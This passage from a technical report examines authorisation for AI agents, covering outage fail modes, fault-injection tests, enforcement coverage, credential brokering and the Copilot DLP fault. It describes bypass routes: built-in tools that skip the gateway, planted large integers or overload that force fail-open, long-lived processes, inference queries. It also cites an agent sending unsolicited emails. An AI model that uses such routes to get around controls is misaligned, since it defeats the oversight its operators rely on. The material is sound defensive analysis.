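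Even an immediate stop takes effect only at the next request. If an agent has already started an export that takes 30 seconds, the export will finish unless the tool or database can cancel it.

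## What happens when the decision point is slow, overloaded or down

Sometimes the decision point gives no answer because it has crashed, lost its database or become overloaded with requests. Default deny doesn't cover this case, because it governs only the answers that the decision point gives. The enforcement point then either refuses the request (fail-closed) or lets it run (fail-open), depending on its fail mode.

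A strict default-deny policy gives no protection during an outage if the enforcement point fails open, meaning that it allows requests when the decision point is down. Suppose a forbid rule normally keeps Dana's assistant away from payroll documents. During the outage nothing evaluates that rule, so the assistant gets the file. Hard denials are lost along with implicit ones, and so are filters if the decision point supplies them. Dana's invoice query would then run without its region condition and return invoices from every region, unless the database applied its own row rules.

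Products have different defaults. Envoy, a widely used network proxy, refuses requests by default when its authorisation service is unavailable, according to its documentation page *External Authorization*. Kubernetes, which runs software across clusters of machines, can send each change to outside services called admission webhooks for approval. By default it rejects the change if a webhook fails, according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*. Oathpost, the system with four interception points, instead fails open, even for a role in enforce mode, until somebody sets the role's fail mode to closed (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*).

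### One request during an outage

Suppose Dana's assistant fetches contract-4471 through Oathpost's client library just after the decision point's database has crashed:

1. The library sends the request with an identifier that will stay the same if it has to retry. It waits up to 2 seconds.
2. The decision point can't use its database, so it returns HTTP status 503, "service unavailable", without a decision.
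3. The library tries again, at most twice, after short random pauses.
4. If every attempt fails, the library applies the fail mode. Under fail-closed, it raises an error and the contract stays unread. Under fail-open, it writes a gap record to the local disk, noting that the call ran without a decision, and then runs the fetch.

If the library sends the request and receives nothing for 2 seconds, it applies the fail mode without retrying, because the decision point may already have recorded a decision. Failing open doesn't remove the delay. If the decision point hangs, a task with 40 calls waits 2 seconds before running each one unchecked, for a total of 80 seconds.

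A shorter time-out reduces that wait but cuts off more checks that are slow but still working. Envoy's sample configuration sets the time-out to 0.25 seconds, while an example in *KEP-3221*, a design document for Kubernetes access checks, sets it to 3 seconds. In Shaw's tests, the slowest 1% of checks took about 0.25 seconds or longer even when nothing was broken, so roughly that share would have timed out with Envoy's sample value.

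Retries help with a brief fault but can prolong an overload. If a client library and a gateway each make three attempts, one tool call can become nine requests, and the agent may then repeat the call itself. Clients usually reduce this load by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay so that they don't all retry at once (randomised exponential backoff).

Google lacked this safeguard during an outage on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), in which Google's customer Ventrata reprints the incident report, traces the outage to Service Control, which checks policy and quotas on each Google Cloud API request. Somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. A bug made Service Control crash on blank fields, so it crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty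 code within 40. But in the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Recovery in one US region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google now plans to spread such data gradually. This conflicts with revocation, which a company wants to reach every decision point at once. A company could reasonably send suspensions and emergency stops through a fast, very simple channel and introduce new policies one region at a time.

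### Breaking a decision point on purpose

Oathpost answers only after it has logged its decision, a rule Shaw calls "no decision without a record". The hash-chained log is in a PostgreSQL database, and the decision point waits until the database has saved the entry to disk. If the decision point can't finish, it returns a 503 error.

Shaw tested whether the log stays complete when parts of the system fail. He sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and usually introduced one fault from the 20th second to the 40th. The 13 kinds of fault were:

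- stopping, killing or freezing the database
- cutting the network to the database, with two different endings, or slowing it by two different amounts
- filling the storage for log entries
- killing the decision point three times during the run
- killing or freezing either the policy engine or Redis, the in-memory store that holds call counters

He ran each fault five times and did five runs without a fault, for 70 runs and 155,946 requests in total. Clients received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals because no decision was available. The remaining 1,668 requests got no answer. A separate program then compared what each client had received with the log, and every decision received appeared there exactly once. After each fault ended, service usually recovered within about a second and always within five.

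Shaw also tested a weakened version, because a checker that never reports a problem might be broken. He set the database to confirm writes before they reached the disk, then killed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had received were missing from the log, with at least one missing in each run. The hash chain still passed verification every time, because the lost entries were the newest and the remaining chain was intact. A valid hash chain is therefore evidence that nobody altered the remaining entries, but it can't show that the log is complete.

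The zero in the main result needs some caution. Losses happen around the moment of a crash, and although the tests included thousands of requests, Shaw caused most faults only five times. A fault that lost a record 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through five runs without losing one. As in his other study of Oathpost, he tested his own system with his own checker on one laptop. He didn't test power loss, or outages during which an enforcing role's request should have been denied.

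### What the faults did to each role

Half of Shaw's requests came from an enforcing, fail-closed role. The others came from a role in observe mode that failed open, and broke the policy on purpose. These are the shares of requests sent during a fault that eventually received a decision:

| Fault | Enforcing, fail-closed role | Observing, fail-open role |
|---|---|---|
| Database killed | 10% | 7% |
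| Database network slowed by 100 ms per round trip | 12% | 12% |
| Log storage full | 36% | 33% |
| Policy engine killed | 2% | 1% |
| Redis killed | 6% | 78% |

A Redis outage is the exception because the decision point itself applies the fail mode when the counters are missing. For any role that isn't both enforcing and fail-closed, it treats the counters as zero and decides anyway. An enforcing role left on Oathpost's default setting can lose its rate limits during the outage while still receiving answers that look normal. The affected rules appear in the log as "not evaluated", so an operator can find these decisions afterwards.

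Freezing the database left requests already in progress waiting, because the database enforces its own time limits on slow statements and couldn't do so while frozen. The decision point immediately refused any requests above its cap of 64 simultaneous requests, which prevented a longer queue.

These tests couldn't show whether a tool ran, so Shaw made another 17,810 calls through the client library. In some runs he killed the database, the decision point or Redis for part of the time, and other runs had no fault. No call by the fail-closed role ran without a recorded allow. Every call by the observing role ran and left a decision, a gap record or both. In the database runs, the library refused 199 of 2,183 fail-closed calls, and 62 of 1,888 observing calls ran with only a gap record.

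Observing roles let forbidden calls run even when the decision point is working, so the test doesn't measure the damage when an enforcing role fails open. It does show that gap records account for unchecked calls.

### The price of a complete log

Writing the log entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. It also limits how many decisions one customer organisation, or tenant, can get. The decision point locks the end of the tenant's hash chain while it writes, so it can add only one entry at a time. In Shaw's benchmark, each write held the lock for about 13 ms, which allows at most

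1,000 / 13 ≈ 77 entries per second

Saving to disk took only about 2.5 ms of this. Shaw estimates that four round trips to the database took 4.5 ms and attributes the rest mainly to preparing the entry. Extra workers don't help much because they all wait for the same lock.

The full decision point sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one tenant, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions, while keeping p99 latency at or below 500 ms. The median rate is enough for about 200 agents if each makes a call every 3.5 seconds. But a single search that checks 200 results individually would use all of that capacity for more than three seconds. Four tenants together completed about three times as many decisions as one because each has its own chain.

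A slower database reduces the limit sharply. With 100 ms added to each round trip, clients received about one decision per second, and with 500 ms added, about one every eight seconds. Shaw estimates that even 3 ms per round trip would roughly halve the limit, and a delay that long is plausible if the database is in another data centre nearby.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the same trade-off in a smaller prototype. It handled 27,193 requests per second, with a median delay of 0.14 ms, when it answered before the record was safely on disk. When it waited, it handled about 242 per second, with a median delay of 16 ms. No design can answer before saving anything and also guarantee that the record survives a crash. Each of the prototype's answers therefore carries a signed receipt stating whether the record was safely stored, so a company could accept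 the faster receipt for public documents and require the slower one for payments.

### The hours a fail-closed system refuses

Oathpost needs four services for a fail-closed decision: the decision point, PostgreSQL, the policy engine and Redis. Suppose each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. All four are then available for this share of the time:

0.999⁴ ≈ 0.9960

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the system refuses requests for

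(1 − 0.9960) × 8,760 ≈ 35 hours a year

One such service alone would be down for about 9 hours. If the four tended to fail together, their outages would overlap and the total would be less than 35 hours.

With a second copy of each service, both copies would in theory be down one millionth of the time, and the system as a whole would refuse requests for about two minutes a year. But this estimate depends much more heavily on failures being independent. The bad policy at Google crashed every copy of Service Control.

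Copies in separate buildings can also fail together. Google Cloud (2026) reported that one of its UK data centres lost power in October 2026, causing more than six hours of disruption. The backup generators didn't start automatically. Their two controllers used the same faulty logic and the same sensors, so both failed in the same way. Workloads then moved to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them, which caused errors for customers who had no machines in the failed building.

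Failing open avoids the refusals but lets requests run unchecked. If a company's agents make 10 calls a second, 35 hours of outages a year would let through about 1.26 million unchecked calls. The policy would probably have allowed most of them, but an attacker needs only a few that it would have refused.

### Refuse or let it run?

The best argument for failing closed is that an attacker may be able to cause the failure. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* reports a defect in Oathpost's hook that kept some calls from reaching the decision point. The hook couldn't encode whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more, so one such number in an argument was enough to trigger the defect. A fail-closed session refused the call, but in a fail-open session the hook didn't stop it, and the only record was a counter. A planted instruction could therefore get a call past the policy in a fail-open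 session by including one large number, even with every server working normally.

Attackers can also exploit overload. When Oathpost has 64 requests in progress, it refuses the next one with a 503, which the client library handles like any other outage. An agent that sends enough requests at once could push its own calls, or another agent's, into fail-open mode. An ordinary agent stuck in a loop would be enough to cause this, even without malicious intent.

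Refusing bad requests slows an agent system very little. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded model responses through four versions of an agent system while injecting faults. When an action lacked valid authority, the fail-open version ran it in all 100 trials, and the three fail-closed versions ran it in none. The simplest fail-closed version was as fast as the fail-open one, at about 319 operations per second on Linux. The full version, which added durable records and recovery, ran at 42. The slowdown came with those additions, so it isn't a reason to fail open.

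Failing open makes the most sense when the check matters less than the service it protects. After the 2025 outage, Google decided to isolate Service Control's functions so that a failed check would no longer stop API requests. That makes sense for a usage quota, because exceeding one for an hour usually does little harm, but much less sense for a rule that bars an agent from payroll data.

Kubernetes recommends failing open for webhooks that modify a request, for example by adding a missing setting, provided that another check inspects the final result. A payment might get such a check if the bank's system verifies it again before sending the money, but once an agent has read a contract, no later check can undo the disclosure.

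A decision point that fails closed can also block its own repair. The Kubernetes documentation describes two webhooks that must approve each other's software before it can start. If both go down together, neither can restart. The same could happen if a company used an agent to repair its decision point and that agent needed the decision point's permission. Operators need tightly restricted access that doesn't depend on the decision point.

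Failing closed seems clearly right to me as the default for confidential data, but refusing access to a product manual for 35 hours would be hard to justify.

### Settings between the two extremes

A company can choose a fail mode for each class of data or action. Kubernetes' *secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) suggests letting critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open. *OpenAgenet* gives a finer division for a network of agents. During an outage, *OpenAgenet* (2026) lets a discovery service show an old snapshot marked with its age, but requires high-risk calls and permission changes to be refused or held. For Dana's company, the settings might look like this:

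| Request | If no decision arrives |
|---|---|
| Read a public product manual | Run it and write a gap record |
| Reread a contract under an unexpired grant | Run it until the grant expires |
| Read payroll data or a merger plan | Refuse it |
| Send a payment | Hold it, then ask for a decision once service returns |

The enforcement point must distinguish these classes without querying the decision point. A general SQL tool can reach both public and payroll tables, so it should fail closed, as should anything without a label.

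Kubernetes' access checks offer another option, which *KEP-3221* calls "NoOpinion". If one authorisation service fails, Kubernetes queries the next, and the request is still denied unless another service allows it. However, another service may allow a request that the failed service would have denied, so a service that enforces hard denials should use the stricter "Deny" setting.

Cached grants keep familiar work going through a short outage. Suppose an enforcement point caches an allow for L minutes, an agent repeats the same request constantly, and an outage lasts d minutes. The cached allow has anywhere from 0 to L minutes left when the outage begins. The average time without permission is then

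- d² / 2L, if the outage is no longer than the cache lifetime
- d − L/2, if it is longer

The example in *KEP-3221* caches allow decisions for 5 minutes. On average, an agent loses permission for 0.9 minutes of a 3-minute outage and 57.5 minutes of a one-hour outage, so a cache barely helps in a long outage.

Extending expired grants until the decision point returns would let a revoked right survive for the whole outage. *Faramesh* (2026) treats a cached decision as valid only while the policy version and other relevant facts are unchanged. An enforcement point that has lost contact can't check whether they have changed, so the expiry time is the only limit on how long it uses the decision. That limit must also apply to other agents that receive the grant. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that delegates a permission can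 shorten the permission's lifetime but never extend it.

Load shedding means refusing some requests early so that the rest get timely answers. Without it, a queue can grow until the decision point is processing requests whose clients have already given up. Shaw suggests, but hasn't tested, having clients send a deadline with each request so that the decision point can drop expired requests. A separate limit for each agent would also keep one agent in a loop from using up everyone's capacity. Shedding is only safe with fail-closed clients, because a fail-open client runs every request that the decision point sheds.

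Gap records make failing open less dangerous by showing what ran unchecked, but somebody still has to check them against the policy after the outage. Oathpost's library delivers the records only later, so if the client's machine is lost in the meantime, its undelivered records are lost too.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a check that compares the log of approved actions with the changes that occurred, without relying on the client. A change without a log entry suggests that something bypassed approval, and an entry without a change suggests a failed action or a false record. Reading a document changes nothing, so to check reads the company needs the document store's own access log.

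### Why a recorded allow doesn't prove that the action ran

Oathpost's log can include decisions that the client never used. In Shaw's 70 runs, 287 requests had a log entry although the client never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, arrived after the library's 2-second limit. A fail-closed client would have refused the call by then, so the log could show that access to a contract was allowed even though nobody read it.

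Under fail-open, a late answer from the decision point can produce two records for one call. This happened 65 times when Shaw killed Redis. The library timed out, wrote a gap record and ran the call, but the decision point still recorded a decision. An auditor who adds up checked and unchecked calls would count these calls twice.

In one case, the database saved an allow decision just before it crashed, but the decision point never received confirmation and returned a 503 error. Shaw concludes from the code that a retry would have created a second decision record for the same call. The retry identifier doesn't prevent this, because the decision point saves it separately from the log entry. Saving both in one database transaction would fix the problem.

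Even if the client receives an allow decision and starts the action, the tool's reply can get lost. Suppose Dana's assistant updates a supplier's payment terms and the connection breaks. Sending the update again may apply it twice, while assuming it worked may hide a failure. Xu tested crashes and repeated requests like these. Each of the three simpler systems repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The full system never did, because it gave every action a fixed identifier and the receiving service ignored duplicates.

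Preventing duplicates doesn't show whether the original action happened. Xu turned off the step that queries the receiving service about unfinished actions after a crash. The system still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where it crashed between the action and its completion record, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. With the step on, it could in every trial. All these trials used a test service that supported both duplicate prevention and status queries, and many business systems support neither.

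*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that revoking permission blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the service completed the first request. Somebody has to ask the service or find its record of the outcome.

Saving the outcome can also fail. Xu's full system saves its evidence after the action and doesn't mark the action complete until that evidence is saved. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. To establish what happened, an audit therefore needs the decision saved before the action, the outcome saved afterwards, and a way to check with the receiving service when the outcome record is missing.

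## Which agent actions never reach the decision point

A policy applies only to requests that pass through an enforcement point. Suppose Dana's company forbids agents to read payroll documents, but a copy of the payroll forecast sits on a drive that the assistant's software can open without going through the gateway. The ban doesn't protect that copy, even if the company proves that no permit overrides the ban and keeps the decision point running all year. The decision log doesn't show the access either, because no enforcement point requested a decision.

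An enforcement point's coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass through it. Poor coverage is harder to notice than a bad rule, because a bad rule leaves wrong decisions in the log. Kodathala encountered this problem when he connected two agent programs to his gateway and left their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, and the gateway received no request. Even a model that isn't hostile can bypass the gateway this way if it has another tool that does the same job.

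### Fifteen paths and eight placements

To measure coverage, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over HTTP, a call to a tool server on the same machine, or a program that the agent's software starts. It then compares eight designs, from no control to a control in the operating system's kernel, the core that programs go through to open files, start other programs or use the network.

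For each path and design, they work out whether the control checks the action, whether something outside the policy blocks it, or neither. Some answers depend on the set-up. If an agent delegates work to a second agent, for example, the check covers the second one only if it shares the first one's enforcement settings. Their analysis gives these counts:

| Where the control sits | Checked | Blocked | Depends on set-up | Unchecked |
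|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Permission checks in the agent's software | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Those checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's software | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
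| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to the software's own checks gives the policy the full request, but it doesn't raise the count, because the software has already checked the HTTP calls that the gateway receives. The "plus a gateway" row may slightly overstate the number of unchecked paths. Two of them are classed as depending on the set-up when the gateway is used alone, and it's hard to see why adding a second control would change that.

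Five paths go unchecked under every design outside the kernel:

- files and connections that the agent's software opens directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- processes that outlast the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent's software

No combination of gateways and in-software checks covers these five. The kernel position covers four of them and may cover the fifth, scheduled jobs, depending on what it monitors. It misses only tools whose effects stay entirely in the agent program's memory, and in-software checks can catch those.

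A control in the kernel has little information about what an action means. When Dana's assistant fetches contract-4471, the control detects only a process opening a connection to a server, so it can't apply a rule about contracts, departments or tasks. It also picks up activity from every unrelated program on the machine. It has to run on the same machine as the agent, which a company usually can't arrange when a vendor hosts the agent. Even on their own servers, Toyoda and colleagues got ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, to load on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. Gateways are the largest group among the existing systems they classified, and ActPlane is the only system they describe as a kernel-level control.

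An agent may not have all 15 paths. If Dana's assistant has only its search, query and fetch tools, with no shell or file access of its own, several of them don't exist for it. Switching off built-in tools that an agent doesn't need may increase coverage more than buying another control.

### What the test runs found

Toyoda and colleagues then ran the same 15 actions under each design. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A script replayed the actions with no model involved, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what took effect, and the researchers compared its record with the control's decision log. When the log showed a denial, they used the sensor's record to confirm that the action hadn't happened.

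With in-software checks and a gateway together, the policy evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without evaluation. ActPlane evaluated seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action. ActPlane's total is far below the 13 paths in the table because the table counts what a kernel control could check from its position, while a real one checks only the operations its developers have connected to it.

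The combined checks evaluated exactly the seven tool calls, and ActPlane evaluated all but one of the other actions, so using both should have covered 14 of the 15. Blocking direct network access should have dealt with the last one, since it stopped both direct network actions in another run. However, nobody has run all three together, and the workload exercised only four of the 15 paths. The table's entries for the other 11 are based on analysis alone.

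The researchers chose the mix of actions to cover different kinds, so the share that went unevaluated, 8 in 15, also isn't an estimate for real agents. An assistant like Dana's might do nearly all its work through tool calls. Checking an action doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, since a badly written policy may allow an action it should deny.

### Credentials that only the gateway holds

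An unchecked route is less dangerous if the agent has no key to the system at the other end. In credential brokering, the gateway therefore keeps the keys and adds them to the calls it allows. Kodathala ranks this as the strongest remedy, followed by locking down the network, and then by a script that scans an agent's configuration for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.

Many agents start out holding their own credentials. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 keys in its shell's start-up file, and another kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read. In Maiti's redesign, each agent has a companion program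 that acts as the broker.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 probes of a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, all of which gave the expected result. Code in the sandbox called GitHub successfully without holding a key, and searches of the environment variables, request headers and 12 usual file locations found none. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no key. An unrelated service replied that authentication was missing, so the broker hadn't sent the GitHub key there.

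The successful GitHub call matters as much as the failures because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. But the test covered only two connections, the researchers work for the company that sells the broker, and they didn't test redirects or a compromised destination.

The second connection failed because the broker put the key in a request header, while the service expected it in the web address. The failure was safe because it exposed nothing, but a team with a deadline might respond by giving the agent the key directly.

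Brokering also leaves several problems unsolved:

- It doesn't narrow what a key permits. Kenney and colleagues score risks out of 25, by judgement rather than measurement. In their view the broker cuts the risk from keys pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with too much access only from 20 to 15.
- Old copies of a key still work. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian of nearly 24 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024 alone. A company that moves to a broker therefore has to replace its existing keys as well as store them somewhere new.
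- Tokens that the broker has already issued stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them, as OpenAI warns.
- A cloud machine may have an identity of its own that gives programs on it access to other services. Kenney and colleagues tried the two usual addresses for obtaining such credentials and could reach neither, but other platforms may leave them open.
- One store of keys is a valuable target. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that its customers had stored there and advised them to replace their keys.

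In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) try to solve the first of these problems with a broker that grants the agent a narrow action, such as an HTTP request in a fixed form, instead of general use of a key. They have built a prototype and set out a plan for evaluating it.

### Refusing network traffic by default

Sending data to an outside website requires no company credential, so brokering does not prevent it. The usual remedy is default-deny egress, which blocks all outbound connections except those to listed destinations. In Maiti's fleet, research agents can reach the model provider, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model provider and two messaging services. The network blocks and logs all other connections, including those from programs that the agent starts.

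The decision point still doesn't evaluate these connections. The network blocks them whether or not the policy would have allowed them. That is good enough for stopping an attempt to send invoices to an unknown address, but getting access to a new supplier portal that Dana needs this afternoon means asking somebody to change the list.

Maintaining that list is the main difficulty. Large web services often change their network addresses, so a rule written for an address goes out of date unless software keeps looking up the service's name. Maiti also reports that agents under development need temporary exceptions. Each exception should have an expiry date, because one that nobody removes is a permanent gap.

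The list also can't distinguish good and bad uses of the same destination. An agent can use GitHub to read code or to publish it, for example. Silverlock notes that network controls can usually identify where traffic is going, but can enforce a rule about the recipient or customer account only if the protocol exposes that detail or a trusted gateway decrypts the traffic. Default-deny egress also doesn't block actions that stay on the machine. Kodathala's locked-down set-up therefore keeps the host's files out of the agent's reach, in addition to making the gateway the only way out of the agent's network.

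Silverlock wants tool checks and network rules to fail independently where possible. If a bug lets a request past the tool check, the network rule should still stop it, and a mistake in the network rules shouldn't give the agent a new tool. In his design, both get the current task and its limits from the same service, so that service has to fail closed.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A control can also miss part of a data store it is supposed to cover. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a user's mail and documents to answer questions. A company can set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from using the content of items labeled confidential. In early 2026, that rule failed in two mail folders.

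Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, which attributes the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and the advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. Office365ITPros wondered whether the fault had always existed or a later change had introduced it.

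The company's rule and the labels were both correct. The public accounts don't establish whether the check never ran on those two folders or ran and had no effect, but the customer's mail was exposed either way. Incoming mail may also have been exposed, even though the inbox was protected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the exposed folders, including the messages people had replied to.

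The control also had gaps by design. In its documentation from spring 2026, Microsoft lists what it covers:

| Content | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Email sent since 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| Older email | No |
| Calendar invitations | No |
| Files in SharePoint or OneDrive | Yes |
| Files stored elsewhere, such as on a laptop | No |
| Files uploaded into a prompt | No, the control can't scan their contents |

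The gap for files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive came from how the software looked up labels. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), it used the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft's fix was to have the Office program on the user's device supply the label instead. Microsoft had planned to finish this by late April, but Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) reports that the date slipped to June.

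In effect, Copilot treated a file as unrestricted when the control couldn't read its label, which is another example of the missing-label problem. Under deny-by-default, a folder or drive that the check missed would probably have shown up as missing answers instead.

### Permissions in the data source

The mail system's own permissions limited the harm. Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who wrote it, so Dana's colleagues couldn't use the fault to read her drafts. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If Copilot had used one account with access to every mailbox and relied on the DLP rule to hide what each user shouldn't see, the same fault could have exposed one employee's mail to another.

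This second layer works on every route into the source, including routes that nobody has listed, but it is usually coarser than the policy. The company wanted a rule that Dana may read her confidential mail and Copilot may not. The mail system enforced only the first half because it treated the request as Dana's. It applied her own rights but not the limits that delegated authority places on the agent and the task.

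A company can improve on this by giving the agent its own identity in the source. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials for a particular task and resource, with the resource enforcing authorisation separately. The document store could then refuse payroll files to any agent, even if the request never passed the gateway. The company would have to keep two copies of the payroll ban consistent, which is a reason to duplicate only the most important bans. The source's permissions also don't protect exported copies, so a spreadsheet saved elsewhere has the permissions of its new location.

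### Listing connectors and comparing logs

A company has to know which routes exist before it can check or close them. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of approved tools and connectors, recording who owns each one, which agents may use it and what effect it should have. The inventory goes out of date quickly because an update may add a write function to a connector that could previously only read data. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping new functions unavailable until the owner has reviewed them.

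The Copilot case suggests that one line per system isn't detailed enough. A line marking email as "protected" would have been wrong even without the fault, because the control didn't cover older messages or calendar invitations. A more useful entry would list the folders, dates, file types and applications the control covers, and mark the rest as blocked or open.

An inventory contains only what people know about. To find the rest, a company can again compare the decision log with the document store's own access log. Suppose the access log shows 10,000 reads by agents in one day, and 9,400 of them match an allow decision:

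coverage = 9,400 / 10,000 = 94%

The other 600 reads either bypassed the check or are missing their log entries. The comparison has to match reads one by one, because allowed requests that never ran could hide the gap in the totals. It also works only if the agent doesn't use Dana's login. The 94% figure may be worse than it sounds if the 600 include reads of the payroll folder.

Settings also diverge between machines. Maiti found different software versions and inconsistent security controls across his nine agents. He built another agent to scan the fleet for exposed credentials and changed settings, and it found four serious problems, which the company fixed. The scanning agent needs tighter control than most of the agents it inspects because it is allowed to reach every machine and the cloud service that issues machine credentials.

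### A test request that must be refused

The most direct way to check coverage is to send a harmless request that the policy forbids and see whether it fails. Toyoda and colleagues do this in every run before measuring anything. Their software attempts one forbidden action and continues only if the control blocks it and the denial appears in the log. They added this step because a control can be running without yet enforcing anything.

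A refusal alone doesn't show that the rule works, since a request also fails when the network is down or a password has expired. The test also needs a matching request that should succeed, like the GitHub call in the broker experiment. Dana's company could put two dummy documents in the same folder and label only one of them "payroll". If the assistant can read only the document without that label, and the logged reason for the refusal is the payroll ban, the rule is working on that route.

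Office365ITPros did something similar by hand. Its author sent a message labelled confidential about an invented project, then asked Copilot about it. Copilot found the message but withheld its content. The fix had already reached his account, so the test could not reveal the fault. He remarks that Sent Items looks like an easy place to test because confidential messages routinely end up there. A customer who ran this test daily would have found the fault within about a day of its appearance. After a policy change, the customer has to wait before testing, because Microsoft's control can take up to four hours to apply an update.

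Each test covers only one route, so a daily test in the inbox would have passed throughout the Copilot fault. Testing six mail folders from three applications, with one message from before 2025 and one from after, takes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 requests. Software can send those easily, but it can't test a connector that nobody has listed.

When a test fails in a vendor's product, the customer can't repair the control. The customer needs a way to cut the assistant off from the affected store until the vendor fixes the control, and someone with the authority to do so.

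## When permitted requests still add up to harm

Even if every action passes through an enforcement point, an agent can do harm with requests that the policy allows, because a decision point normally judges each request separately. For example, Dana's assistant is allowed to read supplier contracts. It is also allowed to email people outside the company, since finance writes to suppliers every day, but it should not send contract terms to an outsider.

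Suppose Dana's assistant fetches contract-4471 and then emails the prices to a rival supplier. The decision point allows the fetch because Dana may read the contract, and it allows the email because the assistant may write to suppliers. Each decision follows the policy, but together they leak the contract's prices. Banning all external email would prevent this, but it would also stop Dana from using the assistant to query an invoice by email. A list of approved recipients wouldn't help, because the rival is a supplier too. The decision point would need input showing that the email's text came from the contract, which a normal decision input doesn't include.

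### Misuse, inference and the wrong purpose

The email to the rival is a misuse of legitimate authority, in which an agent uses its real permissions for something its user never requested. Planted text can cause this, but so can an agent's own mistakes. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, cite a browsing agent that couldn't find what it was looking for, so it collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

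Inference means working out a forbidden fact from permitted answers. Suppose the policy hides individual salaries but allows the total for any group of at least five people. An agent asks for the total for a six-person team and gets $480,000. It then asks for the same team without Lee and gets $395,000. The agent can now work out that Lee earns $85,000, even though both queries obeyed the rule. A person could do this too, but an agent can run hundreds of such queries in a few minutes.

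A single permitted request can cause harm if the data is used for the wrong purpose. Dana is allowed to look up suppliers' contact details to manage their contracts, but the company may have promised not to use them for marketing. The lookup is the same for either purpose. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* argues that agents need constraints based on the norms of each context. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A decision point can check the purpose only if the decision input states it, and a model that writes the purpose itself can invent one as easily as a support case number.

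Developers have extended the decision point in four main ways to deal with these problems:

| Extension | What enters the decision | How it is made | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful rules | The request and a log of earlier events | Fixed conditions on the sequence | What an email contains, and events in other sessions |
| Information-flow rules | Labels on the data, and its destination | Fixed comparison of the two | Unlabelled data, inference, and harmful actions that move no protected data |
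| Task-scoped policies | The user's request, the call and often earlier results | A model writes a policy for the task, and code enforces it | Harm within the task, and vague requests |
| Model-based judges | The conversation, the call and written rules | A model assesses what the call means | Facts outside the conversation, and its own errors |

### Remembering what the agent has read

AWS offers stateful rules in AgentCore through Dogwood, an open-source language based on Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the policy engine records each session's events and checks every request against them, whereas standard Cedar considers only the current request. Dogwood still denies by default, and a forbid still overrides any permit. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it has received that account's balance within the past hour. The engine checks this by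 matching the transfer's account number to that of an earlier balance response.

Dana's company could forbid external email once the assistant has fetched a confidential contract in the same session. That would stop the leak to the rival, but it would also block a message about a delivery date, because the log records the fetch but not whether the email uses any of the contract. The rule would also miss the leak if the assistant saved the prices in a note and emailed them from a new session.

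Stateful rules can make inference harder too. A rule could refuse a request for a group's total salary if the group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. But several totals together can reveal one person's salary even when no two do, and colleagues can pool answers from separate sessions.

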